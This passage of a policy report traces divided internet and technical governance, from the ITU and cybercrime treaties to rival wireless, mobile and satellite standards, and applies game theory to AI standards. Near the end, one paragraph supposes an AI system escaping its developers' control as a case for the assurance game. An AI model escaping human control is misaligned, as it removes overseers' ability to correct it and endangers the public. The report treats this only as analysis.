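The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada refused to sign. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reported that they objected to late additions extending the regulations to the internet. None of the disputed articles mentions the internet, so the objection was more about what the ITU might do later than about any duty in the text. According to the conference chairman's figures in Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty*, 89 states signed and 55 did not. The division cut across regions.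 In Asia and the Pacific, China, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand signed, while Australia and India did not.

The revised regulations took effect in January 2015, but the 1988 version continued to apply to states that had not accepted them. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* warned just after the conference that having two frameworks could be confusing, particularly in Asia. In practice little changed. A Thai operator carrying a call to Australia still negotiates terms with an Australian operator, because the new treaty allows operators to set terms by commercial contract. Although ITU officials stressed in 2012 that most of the world's people lived in signatory states, the states that refused to sign carried most of the world's internet traffic, as CircleID (2012) observed, and their companies had no reason to change how they connected to each other. Two ITU expert groups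 later reviewed the regulations but did not agree on whether to revise them again.

### Two conventions on cybercrime

Governments have gone further on cybercrime, where they now have two binding treaties. Each obliges its parties to outlaw the same acts, give their police certain powers, and help each other collect evidence. The common list of crimes makes this help easier to get, because many countries will assist only if the act is also a crime under their own law.

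The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the older treaty for signature in Budapest in 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa also helped draft it. Russia has refused to join and, according to *Sovereign or Global Internet?*, argues that the convention's very existence is an attempt to violate sovereignty. One of its objections is to a clause that lets police access data stored in another country if someone with lawful authority over the data consents.

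Russia circulated a draft UN treaty in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin negotiations, over the opposition of the United States and Europe. The dissatisfied coalition had moved the subject to a forum where it could win a vote, much as developed countries had once moved patents from WIPO into trade talks.

The result was nevertheless close to the Budapest Convention, which Russia had rejected. Under the 2019 resolution, negotiators had to take existing instruments into full consideration, according to EU Monitor, and Western states pressed hard for the Budapest wording. Russia had wanted to outlaw extremism and subversion, but the final text covers hacking and fraud instead, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion,' and 'discrediting the authorities'*. In the last session Iran, with Russian support, forced seven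 votes on human rights safeguards. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that only about twenty states voted against the safeguards each time. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus in December 2024, and Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi the following October.

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Council of Europe members, and other states that all the parties agree to invite | Any UN member |
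| Crimes | Hacking, illegal interception, damage to data and systems, computer forgery and fraud, child abuse images, copyright infringement | Nearly the same, without copyright but with grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Evidence sharing | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the listed crimes and of any crime punishable by four years or more in prison |
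| Named safeguards | Proportionality, independent supervision, and "adequate protection" of rights under named human rights treaties | Independent review, effective remedy and proportionality, under domestic law and unnamed human rights obligations |
| In force | Since 2004 | Not yet |

Propp and Kennedy-Mayo cite a Council of Europe analysis that found the first eight UN offences and the police powers "more or less identical" to their Budapest counterparts. Small differences in wording can still matter. Budapest's fraud offence requires the victim to lose property, while the UN version also covers deception that makes people do something they would not otherwise have done. Critics worry that prosecutors could use the broader wording against security researchers, who sometimes pose as someone else to test a system.

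### Why so many states joined both

By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention but only three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The three that ratified it, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, all rejected the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Qatar also opted out of the articles on child abuse images, grooming and intimate images, saying that they contradict Islamic law.

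The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* records two more, Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October, which brings the total to 84. Of these, 44 had signed the UN convention by October. Azerbaijan is the only state to have ratified both. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both AI coalitions, signed the UN convention in Hanoi and joined the Budapest Convention less than a year later.

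Other states in both treaties include Brazil, France, Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. The United States, Japan and Ukraine belong only to Budapest, while China, India and Russia have signed only the UN text. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted that Iran, North Korea and several of their adversaries signed in Hanoi.

For a state already in the Budapest Convention, the UN treaty mainly adds countries it can cooperate with. For example, a prosecutor in Ghana tracing money from an online scam can already request data under the Budapest Convention if the server is in Germany. If the server is in Vietnam, the Budapest Convention doesn't cover the request, but the UN convention could provide a legal route once it is in force and Ghana has ratified it. Joining the UN convention also gives a state a say in how the parties apply it and whether they add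 to it.

States have stayed outside the Budapest Convention for different reasons. Some saw it as a European project on which they had not been consulted, and joining requires the approval of every existing party. States can join the UN convention without an invitation, and it also offers poorer countries a forum for cooperation and training.

The two treaties may even have helped each other. More than ten countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined Budapest during the UN talks, partly because Western governments encouraged them to. Budapest has also influenced laws in countries that haven't joined it. The Council of Europe estimated that by December 2025, 134 states had criminal laws largely matching Budapest's main offences. Many governments can therefore meet most of the UN convention's requirements with laws they already have.

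### What critics say the UN convention adds

Civil society groups and technology companies object mainly to the treaty's broad police powers and weak safeguards. Each party must let its police preserve data, search systems and intercept messages for any crime committed through a computer, including acts that only that country treats as crimes. The UN human rights office complained that the safeguards article lists possible protections but lets states decide when and how to apply them. Companies also worry that a government could force a visiting engineer to reveal how to get into a protected system.

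Part of this criticism also applies to Budapest, since its police powers are equally broad. The main difference is in who uses them. Candidates for Budapest go through a review of their laws and safeguards, whereas the UN convention is open to governments that jail people for criticising them. Its drafters added safeguards in response. Article 6 rules out any reading of the convention that would permit the suppression of free expression and other rights. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo call this provision new for a UN criminal treaty. A state may also refuse to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that a request is meant to punish somebody for their political opinions.

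This protection depends on the country that receives the request. If a government asks Germany for a dissident's messages and calls the case terrorism, German officials can refuse. If it asks a government that shares its view of dissent, nobody involved has a reason to object. The two governments could cooperate without the convention, but it would give them a standard procedure and some international legitimacy.

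The next dispute is over a protocol that could add more crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe a Chinese proposal to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and to hold advertising, technical and payment firms liable if they should have known that criminals used their services. Russia's draft includes extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed online. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding any offence. States are due to discuss a protocol in January 2027.

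States have also failed to agree on how much non-governmental groups may participate in meetings of the convention's parties, so the dispute over multistakeholder governance continues within an intergovernmental treaty. If the parties adopted a protocol like the Russian draft, the two conventions would no longer cover nearly the same crimes. States that belong to both conventions could still comply with both by not joining the protocol.

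American absence also limits the UN convention because US companies hold vast amounts of electronic evidence. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that the convention's success as a worldwide system for sharing such evidence may depend on whether the United States joins. Until then, Budapest will remain the more useful treaty for many investigators. The same analysis lists four regional instruments besides the two conventions and attributes the fragmentation largely to competing ideas of sovereignty. Cybercrime therefore has a regime complex as well as a contest between two camps.

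### Where the UN brought rival talks together

Governments have had more success merging their talks on how states themselves should behave online. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up both a small expert group, proposed by the United States, and a working group open to all member states, proposed by Russia. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021, and a single open group then took over. In July 2025 its members agreed on a permanent mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026.

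The mechanism builds on limited earlier agreement. In 2015 government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the General Assembly later endorsed them. States have also built a directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. Russia still wants a binding treaty, while Western states prefer to apply existing international law. The mechanism works by consensus and cannot punish a state that breaks the norms, so the merger gives rivals one place to talk but does not ensure that they behave differently.

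The General Assembly's 20-year review of its internet summits had a similar result. At the last summit, in Tunis in 2005, governments had accepted a role for companies and civil society and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make rules. In December 2025 the Assembly made the forum permanent. The decision secured a multistakeholder meeting inside the UN but did not settle which questions governments should decide alone.

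### What stayed common and what divided

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) sorts fragmentation into three kinds by cause. Technical fragmentation comes from conditions in the infrastructure that stop systems from fully exchanging data. Governmental fragmentation comes from state policies that keep people from creating, sharing or reaching information. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices with the same effect, such as a film service blocking viewers in some countries. The kinds can overlap, as when a government orders an internet provider to return false answers to requests for a banned website.

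Technical fragmentation between the blocs has remained slight. Every device on the public internet needs an address that others can recognise. Each network sends neighbouring networks a list of the addresses it can reach, and they pass this information on so that data can be routed worldwide. This works between countries with opposing laws, provided that their equipment uses the same protocols and no two networks use the same addresses.

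After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's national domains, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying that it had to stay neutral and that its job was to keep the internet working. If it had agreed, other governments would have had a strong reason to build an address system outside ICANN's control.

A more direct challenge came in 2019, when the Chinese company Huawei and several Chinese partners asked the ITU to start work on a new network protocol, known as "New IP". They argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the very short delays needed for uses such as remote surgery, or connect very different kinds of networks well. Members of the Internet Engineering Task Force replied that engineers could extend the existing protocols and that a second design would create incompatible networks. Other critics feared that New IP would make it easier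 for operators to cut off individual users. The ITU never adopted the proposal.

Political resistance helped stop New IP, but the proposal also had a practical weakness. A network that switched to an incompatible protocol would need converters to reach all the others, and its users would bear the cost without reaching anyone new. Most of the world would have to adopt such a protocol before it became useful, whereas a government can start filtering content on its own.

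Many governments have blocked foreign platforms. China blocks Google and Facebook, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and India banned TikTok in 2020. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market. That law concerned foreign ownership and data more than any particular content, but it shows that a state can support an open internet and still exclude a platform.

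Rules on data are more mixed. The European Union restricts exports of personal data, but its adequacy decisions let the data flow freely to countries whose protection it has judged good enough. Other rules conflict. An American law of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if they store it abroad. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies may not give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. A company subject to both laws may therefore be unable to meet an American demand for data stored in China without breaking Chinese law.

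### The five tests, layer by layer

| Layer | Can a state or firm be on both sides? | Do duties contradict? | Shared floor | Gateways | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing and routing | There is only one system | No | Common protocols and addresses | Hardly needed | Stable |
| Telecommunications treaties | States accept the old or new rules, but all stay in the ITU | Little sign of it | The ITU and its founding treaties | Contracts between operators | Little movement |
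| Cybercrime | Yes, 44 states have signed or joined both | Rarely | Very similar crimes and police powers | States that belong to both | More overlap, but a disputed protocol |
| State conduct online | Rivals share one forum | No | Voluntary norms | Contact directory | Forums merged, substance still disputed |
| Data | Often, at a cost | Sometimes | Little at the global level | EU adequacy decisions | More restrictions |
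| Content and platforms | Some firms are shut out | Often | Human rights treaties, which states interpret differently | Few | More bans |

Addressing and routing never split, so they show how a shared system survives rather than how rivals converge. The telecommunications treaties coexist with little friction. The cybercrime conventions lean towards interoperation because many states are in both camps, but one convention is not yet in force and no formal arrangement connects the two. Data rules interoperate among some countries, while divisions have hardened between others. Divisions in the platform market have also hardened in several places.

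The layers differ mainly in how much cooperation a government needs from other countries. A government can block a website alone, but it needs help from at least one foreign state to collect evidence abroad, and it would need nearly everybody's cooperation to replace the address system. The common layers also reduce the economic losses from maintaining the divided ones, because a Chinese exporter who cannot open Google can still email a customer in Germany. China would lose much more from its filters if they also cut off its foreign trade.

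## Technical standards: why some rival standards merged and others stayed apart

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or lets buyers know what a product or company has achieved. Committees of engineers from companies, universities and public agencies write most standards. Standards are usually voluntary until a government makes them law or a large customer requires them, so a country can reject one without breaking a treaty.

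Network effects, which kept the internet's address system whole, can still put anyone who rejects a standard alone at a serious disadvantage. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as other people adopt it. Ten people on a messaging network can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If the twenty split into two equal networks that do not connect, they can form only 90. New IP would have put its first adopters on the smaller of two unconnected networks.

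Network effects don't always lead to a single standard. The mobile industry went from several standards to one, but China's wireless security standard failed internationally and still survived in Chinese phones. The world's satellite navigation systems never merged, although an ordinary phone can combine their signals.

### China's WAPI and Wi-Fi

A wireless network needs a way to confirm each device's identity and encrypt its data. By 2001 researchers had shown how to break Wi-Fi's first method. In May 2003 China issued two standards that kept Wi-Fi's radio technology but replaced its security method with China's own, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). The standards were due to become compulsory in December 2003, according to a timeline that Rollins presented at an American National Standards Institute conference.

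The government then postponed the deadline to June 2004, but it also published a list of Chinese companies that foreign makers would have to take as production partners. Much of the opposition abroad came from this licensing rule, since foreign companies could get the technology only through these partners. Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, put the number of listed companies at two dozen and found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi.

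In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each said it would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin. China needed the chips and the companies needed the market, so both would have lost from a break. In April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of companies' comments and take part in international standards work on it, according to the US trade representative's office.

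International recognition would have had legal value for China. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that makes a technical standard compulsory should normally base it on an international one, unless the international standard would fail to meet a legitimate aim such as national security. In October 2005 China submitted WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where it competed with 802.11i, an improved Wi-Fi security standard from the engineers' association IEEE. Members voted on each proposal separately. InformationWeek reported that 86 percent had supported 802.11i and 22 percent WAPI by March 2006.

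Some members explained that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process and had not disclosed its security algorithms, so outsiders could not check them. Some also complained of intense lobbying. According to *A New WAPI*, a commentary from that month, IEEE's working group wrote that non-Chinese companies had tried and failed for two years to obtain a WAPI device. The head of the firm behind WAPI accused Intel of backroom manoeuvres to prevent a vote. China appealed against the result, but in June its delegation walked out of the appeal meeting in the Czech Republic, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

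WAPI survived in China, where officials told the US government in September 2009 that they would approve internet-enabled phones with Wi-Fi only if the phones also supported WAPI. According to a WTO paper that questions this policy, China had never put the requirement in writing. The iPhone went on sale in China that October without Wi-Fi, and a version with both standards followed in 2010. The 2003 plan would have shut out every company that refused a Chinese partner, but the later rule mainly added a feature to phones sold in China.

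### How rival 3G standards gave way to one

Mobile networks had a similar division on a much larger scale. In the 1990s Europe, the United States and Japan used incompatible digital systems, so a traveller's phone often did not work abroad. In December 1998 several regional standards bodies set up the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write shared specifications. 3GPP's *Made for the Global Market* describes the aim as avoiding a different standard in each country or region. The project's partners now include bodies from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to ATIS, the American partner.

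Third-generation (3G) mobile networks split among three competing standards. European and Japanese companies backed W-CDMA, Qualcomm and several American and Korean operators backed CDMA2000, and the Chinese government backed TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang had developed with Siemens. W-CDMA and CDMA2000 sent and received on separate frequencies, while TD-SCDMA alternated between sending and receiving on a single frequency. In 2004 talks, China told the United States that its operators could choose which standard to use. But when it issued 3G licences in January 2009, it assigned a different standard to each of its three operators and gave TD-SCDMA to the largest, China Mobile.

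China was still less confrontational over TD-SCDMA than it had been over WAPI. *China's ICT standards policy after the WTO accession* classes WAPI as "techno-nationalism" and TD-SCDMA as "techno-globalism". China had developed that standard with a foreign partner and taken it through the ITU and 3GPP, so its engineers were already taking part in both bodies when work on the next generation began.

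The split ended with 4G. 3GPP gave its 4G standard, LTE, two modes that shared most of their specifications. One mode sent and received on separate frequencies, and the other alternated between sending and receiving on a single frequency, as TD-SCDMA had done. China Mobile could therefore adopt the common standard and keep its preferred way of using spectrum. Verizon, an American operator that used CDMA2000, chose LTE in 2007, and Qualcomm dropped its planned successor to CDMA2000 a year later. WiMAX, a rival that Intel had promoted, lasted until its main American network closed in 2016. Issam Toufik, the technology chief of the European partner in 3GPP, said it had taken decades and several generations to reach a single global standard with 5G, according to Communications Daily's *6G Deployments Won't Really Start in 2030, AT&T Warns* (2024).

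Operators replace much of their equipment with each generation, about once a decade, so changing standards then costs them far less than changing mid-generation. Patents also reduced the losses for companies whose own standards failed, because they could still earn money from the common one. Companies that contribute inventions to a 3GPP standard commit to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and they can collect royalties from everyone who uses it.

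Chips that handled several standards also reduced the reward for winning, because they lowered the cost of switching between standards. In a working paper on mobile standards, Marukawa argues that the intensity of a standards war depends on this cost and on the expected size of the market. If switching is expensive, the winner can keep its customers for years, so rivals have more reason to fight.

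India later departed from the common standard with 5Gi, a variant of 5G designed for large rural cells. The ITU approved 5Gi separately, but Indian operators warned that it would require different equipment. In 2021 India's standards body agreed to merge 5Gi's main features into the 3GPP specifications.

### 6G at the end of 2026

Work on 6G still runs through a single process, 3GPP. All seven of its partner bodies, including China's, announced in December 2023 that they would develop 6G there (3GPP, 2023). A Chinese vice minister called for a "unified global 6G standard" in November 2024, but *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting* (Schindler, 2024) noted that some analysts already heard talk of competing technologies in 3GPP meetings. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, thinks complete fragmentation is unlikely because most states cannot dictate their own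 standards. It considers two blocs more likely, one around the United States and one around China.

The engineering work does not yet show such a split. By June 2026 3GPP had settled several basic design choices, including the waveform that base stations will transmit, and had agreed to write the specifications between March 2027 and the end of 2028. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* forecasts the first specifications in early 2029 and commercial systems in 2030. A rival could still appear during the ITU's process. The ITU will accept candidate technologies from February 2027 and should finalise its own detailed specifications in early 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026).

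Governments have begun to organise around 6G too. In July 2026 the United States and 24 other governments affirmed the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), which the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, had drafted. They want "like-minded nations" to shape the technology and may coordinate their positions in standards bodies, but the text leaves each government free to take its own position. They also promise not to duplicate the industry's technical work. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) points out that the group cannot set standards and does not include India, Mexico, Thailand or Vietnam.

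In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* that, according to the analyst Stéphane Téral, disputes over spectrum and network architecture remain. Different frequency bands in different countries would make phones more complicated, a problem manufacturers have dealt with in every generation, but a second radio design would be much more serious.

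The equipment market has already split further than the standards. Huawei and Ericsson build base stations to the same 5G specifications, but American regulators stopped authorising new Huawei equipment in 2022. Trade restrictions also nearly damaged work on the shared standards. After the US restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, American companies feared that discussing technology with its engineers in a standards committee might count as an illegal export, and some held back. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department changed the rule to let them share technology for standards work. The US government evidently wanted to keep Huawei out of American networks without leaving the company's engineers to write the standards alone.

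### Four navigation systems in one phone

Governments never tried to agree on a single satellite navigation system. The US military runs GPS, and any country whose ships, power grids and missiles depend on it has to trust the US government to keep it available. Russia runs GLONASS, the European Union runs Galileo, and China completed the worldwide version of its BeiDou system in 2020.

A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. If it mixes satellites from two systems, the difference between the systems' clocks is a fifth unknown, so it needs five. On a street between tall buildings, a phone may receive signals from only three satellites in each of two systems, which is too few to find its position with either system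 alone but enough with both.

Two satellite navigation systems are compatible if their signals do not disturb each other, and interoperable if a receiver can combine them to get a better result. The United States and Europe dealt with compatibility first because an early design for Galileo overlapped with a new American military signal. The United States objected that in a war it could not jam Galileo locally without jamming its own military signal. In 2004 they agreed to keep the military signals apart and to cooperate on civil ones.

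The United States and China followed the same order. The operators of GPS and BeiDou began technical talks in 2007 and settled frequency compatibility under ITU rules in 2010. The two governments opened wider consultations in 2014, and in December 2017 they signed a *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability*. It concludes that users can combine one civil signal from each system without making the receiver significantly more expensive or complex. Neither government gave up its satellites or opened its military signals to the other.

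Phone makers combined rival satellite navigation systems without waiting for diplomatic agreements. RNT Foundation's *China, US Cooperate on SatNav* (2017) reported that manufacturers had long been building phones that used Russian, Chinese and European signals, and that American users were technically breaking US rules on receiving foreign satellites. Regulators approved the use of Galileo signals in 2018. Official US cooperation with Russia has been on hold since April 2014, according to the American government's summary *U.S. Cooperation Efforts*, but phones still combine GLONASS with GPS. Russia publishes the technical details of its civil signals, so manufacturers can use them without an agreement between the two governments.

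The same summary quotes current US policy, which is to "ensure compatibility" with foreign systems generally but to encourage interoperability "with likeminded nations". The US government still wants every operator to avoid interference, since that protects GPS. It seems less committed to helping users benefit from a rival's satellites.

The five tests give a different result for each technology:

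| Test | Wi-Fi and WAPI | Mobile standards | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm use both? | Only with a Chinese partner under the 2003 plan, more easily by 2010 | Yes, at a cost that fell as chips improved | Yes, cheaply |
| Do requirements contradict? | No, since one device can support both | No, and one set now applies | No |
| Shared floor | Wi-Fi's radio technology | 3GPP and the ITU | ITU frequency rules |
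| Gateways | Phones that support both | Phones that support several standards | Receivers that combine signals |
| Outcome | Wi-Fi won abroad, and both coexist in China | Convergence | Interoperation |

### The coordination game

Game theory can explain much of this variation. Suppose blocs A and B each choose between standards X and Y. A prefers X, perhaps because its companies own the patents, and B prefers Y for the same reason. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

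| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both blocs use X, B does worse than if both used Y, but switching to Y alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. If both use Y, A is in the same position. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The blocs disagree over which standard to adopt, but once they have agreed on one, neither wants to leave it.

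Reaching agreement is harder than keeping it. If the blocs have to choose without talking, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each picks its own favourite with a probability of 3/5. They then choose the same standard only 48 percent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite. Standards committees are useful partly because they let the sides settle on a choice before anyone builds a factory.

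In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein called this a dilemma of common aversions. The two sides disagree about the best outcome, but both want to avoid a mismatch. In his terms, they need to coordinate, which they can do through a self-enforcing convention, such as driving on the same side of the road.

### What a gateway changes

Now suppose engineers build a gateway, such as a receiver that reads both signals. Each bloc can then keep its own standard and still connect to the other, an outcome worth 2.5 to each.

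| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two common standards are no longer stable. If both use X, B can now raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5 by returning to Y, and A can gain the same amount by returning to X if both use Y. The only equilibrium is separate but connected systems, where adopting the other's standard would reduce either side's payoff from 2.5 to 2.

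Even an imperfect gateway has this effect if it is worth more than 2 to each bloc, which is what a bloc gets by adopting the other's standard. If the gateway loses some data or adds some cost and is worth only 2.2 to each, the blocs will still stay apart, though their combined payoff is 4.4 and a common standard would give them 5. A mediocre gateway can therefore prevent convergence that would have left the two sides better off overall. If the gateway is worth less than 2, the blocs are back in the original game and have a reason to agree on one standard.

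Satellite navigation fits this model well. Receivers that combine systems cost little more than ordinary ones, and every government values its independence, so none has a reason to give up its own satellites. Mobile standards fit less well, because phones that handled several standards were also a gateway, and the model predicts that they would have kept the standards apart.

The mobile industry could also create a new standard from parts of both old ones, an option not shown in the table. If such a compromise is worth 2.8 to each side, both prefer it to the gateway. They still have to switch together, because a bloc that adopts the compromise alone may have nobody to connect to. The start of a new generation of mobile technology gave every operator a reason to switch at about the same time. Royalties can also make a shared standard acceptable to both sides, without a new design. If both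 blocs use X and A pays B half a point, each ends up with 2.5, and B no longer has a reason to prefer the gateway.

Gateways also create a dependence that the payoffs don't include. Once both sides have built separate systems around a converter, shutting it down returns them to (0, 0), and neither can switch quickly. The navigation gateway is fairly safe because it is built into billions of privately made receivers. A gateway that depends on a government's continued approval would be easier to close.

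### How power decides which standard wins

Stein's argument explains why a common standard lasts, but not why that standard is X rather than Y. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, considers the choice between them the main question. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the original game, both common standards are on the frontier and the mismatch is not. Krasner argues that states in global communications have mostly fought over which point on the frontier to choose, and that their interests and relative power explain the result. On this view, better information or a better-designed institution will not settle the dispute, because the parties already understand it and want different things.

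Krasner describes several uses of power in such a game. A strong state can decide who takes part, as China tried to do by naming the companies that could make WAPI products. It can move first and make others adapt, since B's best reply is X once A has committed to X. Wi-Fi had this advantage in 2003 because laptop makers around the world had already adopted it. A state can also change the payoffs. China did this by threatening to close its market to ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, and the American chip makers did it by threatening to stop selling there.

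The WAPI dispute alone cannot show how much power mattered, because ISO members also objected to WAPI's secrecy, which favoured the same side as American pressure. The history of mobile standards is better evidence for Krasner. China had little influence over 2G, but by the time 3GPP designed LTE, China had the world's largest mobile market and capable manufacturers, and the common standard included a mode that suited it. China's growing power had shifted the terms of agreement in its favour, even as the agreement became wider.

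### When agreement does not enforce itself

Some disputes are instead prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose each bloc can either restrain a dangerous activity or continue it. A bloc that continues gains an advantage over a rival that holds back, but both are worse off if both continue than if both hold back.

| | B restrains itself | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

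If B holds back, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by holding back. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

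Stein called this a dilemma of common interests. It requires collaboration, by which he meant a more formal arrangement with ways to detect cheating and ensure compliance. In the example, a penalty of more than one point would make restraint the better choice if cheating were always detected. If inspectors caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed four points.

Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty. Suppose the blocs play the game every year, each year is followed by another with probability *d*, and either side permanently stops restraining itself once it sees the other cheat. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if *d* is at least 1/3. If cheating stays hidden for two years, *d* has to be at least 0.58, so slow detection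 makes cooperation considerably harder. The calculation assumes that a victim of cheating can respond, and it fails if one breach gives a decisive and permanent advantage.

A gateway does not help here, because a state that restrains itself still loses when its rival carries on, however well their systems connect.

### Which game is an AI standard?

The most prominent international standards on AI come from SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Regional and national committees write standards too. A European one is preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and Chinese committees have issued many of their own. The standards range from vocabulary to risk management, and the incentives to comply vary.

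Agreeing on a file format is mostly a coordination problem. ONNX, which Microsoft and Facebook introduced in 2017, lets developers train a model with one software framework and run it with another. Baidu and Huawei have frameworks that compete with American ones, yet both provide tools for converting models to ONNX. A developer who exports a faulty file mainly hurts their own users, so the format needs no inspectors. But agreeing on a format is no longer a coordination problem if a dominant company prefers incompatibility because it keeps customers from leaving.

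Rival labels for AI-generated content can also coexist. Since September 2025 China has required companies to label AI-generated files in their metadata, while many Western companies use a provenance format called C2PA. A picture can carry both labels, and developers can write software that reads both. Such software acts as a gateway between the formats, so they may stay separate for years without much harm. Honest labelling is a separate problem, because a propagandist gains by removing the label in either format.

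ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that follows it has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the standard. The standard does not set a maximum level of risk or require a model to pass a particular test, so two companies with very different ideas of acceptable risk could both be certified.

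Choosing such a standard is again a coordination problem, because a company selling in many countries would rather prepare for one audit than for five. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary national standard in 2024, so both blocs can use the same text. Complying with it is partly a small-scale prisoner's dilemma, because a company saves money if it writes the required documents and changes little else, and customers who cannot tell the difference will pay it the same. Auditors are there to limit that temptation. Mutual recognition, meaning whether one bloc should accept certificates or safety tests from the other, is a separate question.

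A limit on dangerous capabilities comes closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments agree that their companies will not build models whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in power grids exceeds a certain level. Each government would be safer if both complied, but each might want such a model for its own intelligence services and would fear being the only one without it. Wide adoption makes a file format self-enforcing, but it does not do the same for this rule, because the advantage of breaking the rule is greatest when everyone else complies.

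A test of an AI model's capability can look like an ordinary technical standard, and engineers from both sides may easily agree on it while it is only a research tool. Once the score determines which models a company may build, each side will prefer a test that its own models pass and will have a reason to hide bad results. A shared test therefore makes compliance with a limit easier to check, but it does not give anyone a reason to comply.

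Some limits may be easier to keep than this suggests. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that the side that carries on alone gets the best result. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own model, building it could hurt them as much as anyone. Suppose this lowers the payoff for carrying on alone from 4 to 2. Mutual restraint and mutual recklessness are then both equilibria, because a bloc that abandons restraint alone falls from 3 to 2, and a bloc that stops alone still falls from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will, so evidence about the other's conduct matters more than punishment.

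The game the two governments are playing depends on the danger and on what they believe about it. An AI system for attacking foreign computer networks mainly threatens other countries, so the situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma. With a system that its developers cannot control, the situation is closer to the assurance game, but only if both governments believe that the system could escape control and each knows that the other believes it. A government that expects to keep control will still see a payoff of 4.

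## The two AI blocs: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Neither of the two main AI coalitions of governments limits how dangerous a system its members may build. The United States leads Pax Silica, which concentrates on the supply of chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. It is based on a declaration for partners that the United States trusts. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which concentrates on spreading AI to countries that have little of it. WAICO is based on a treaty open to any state.

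### What Pax Silica's members have signed

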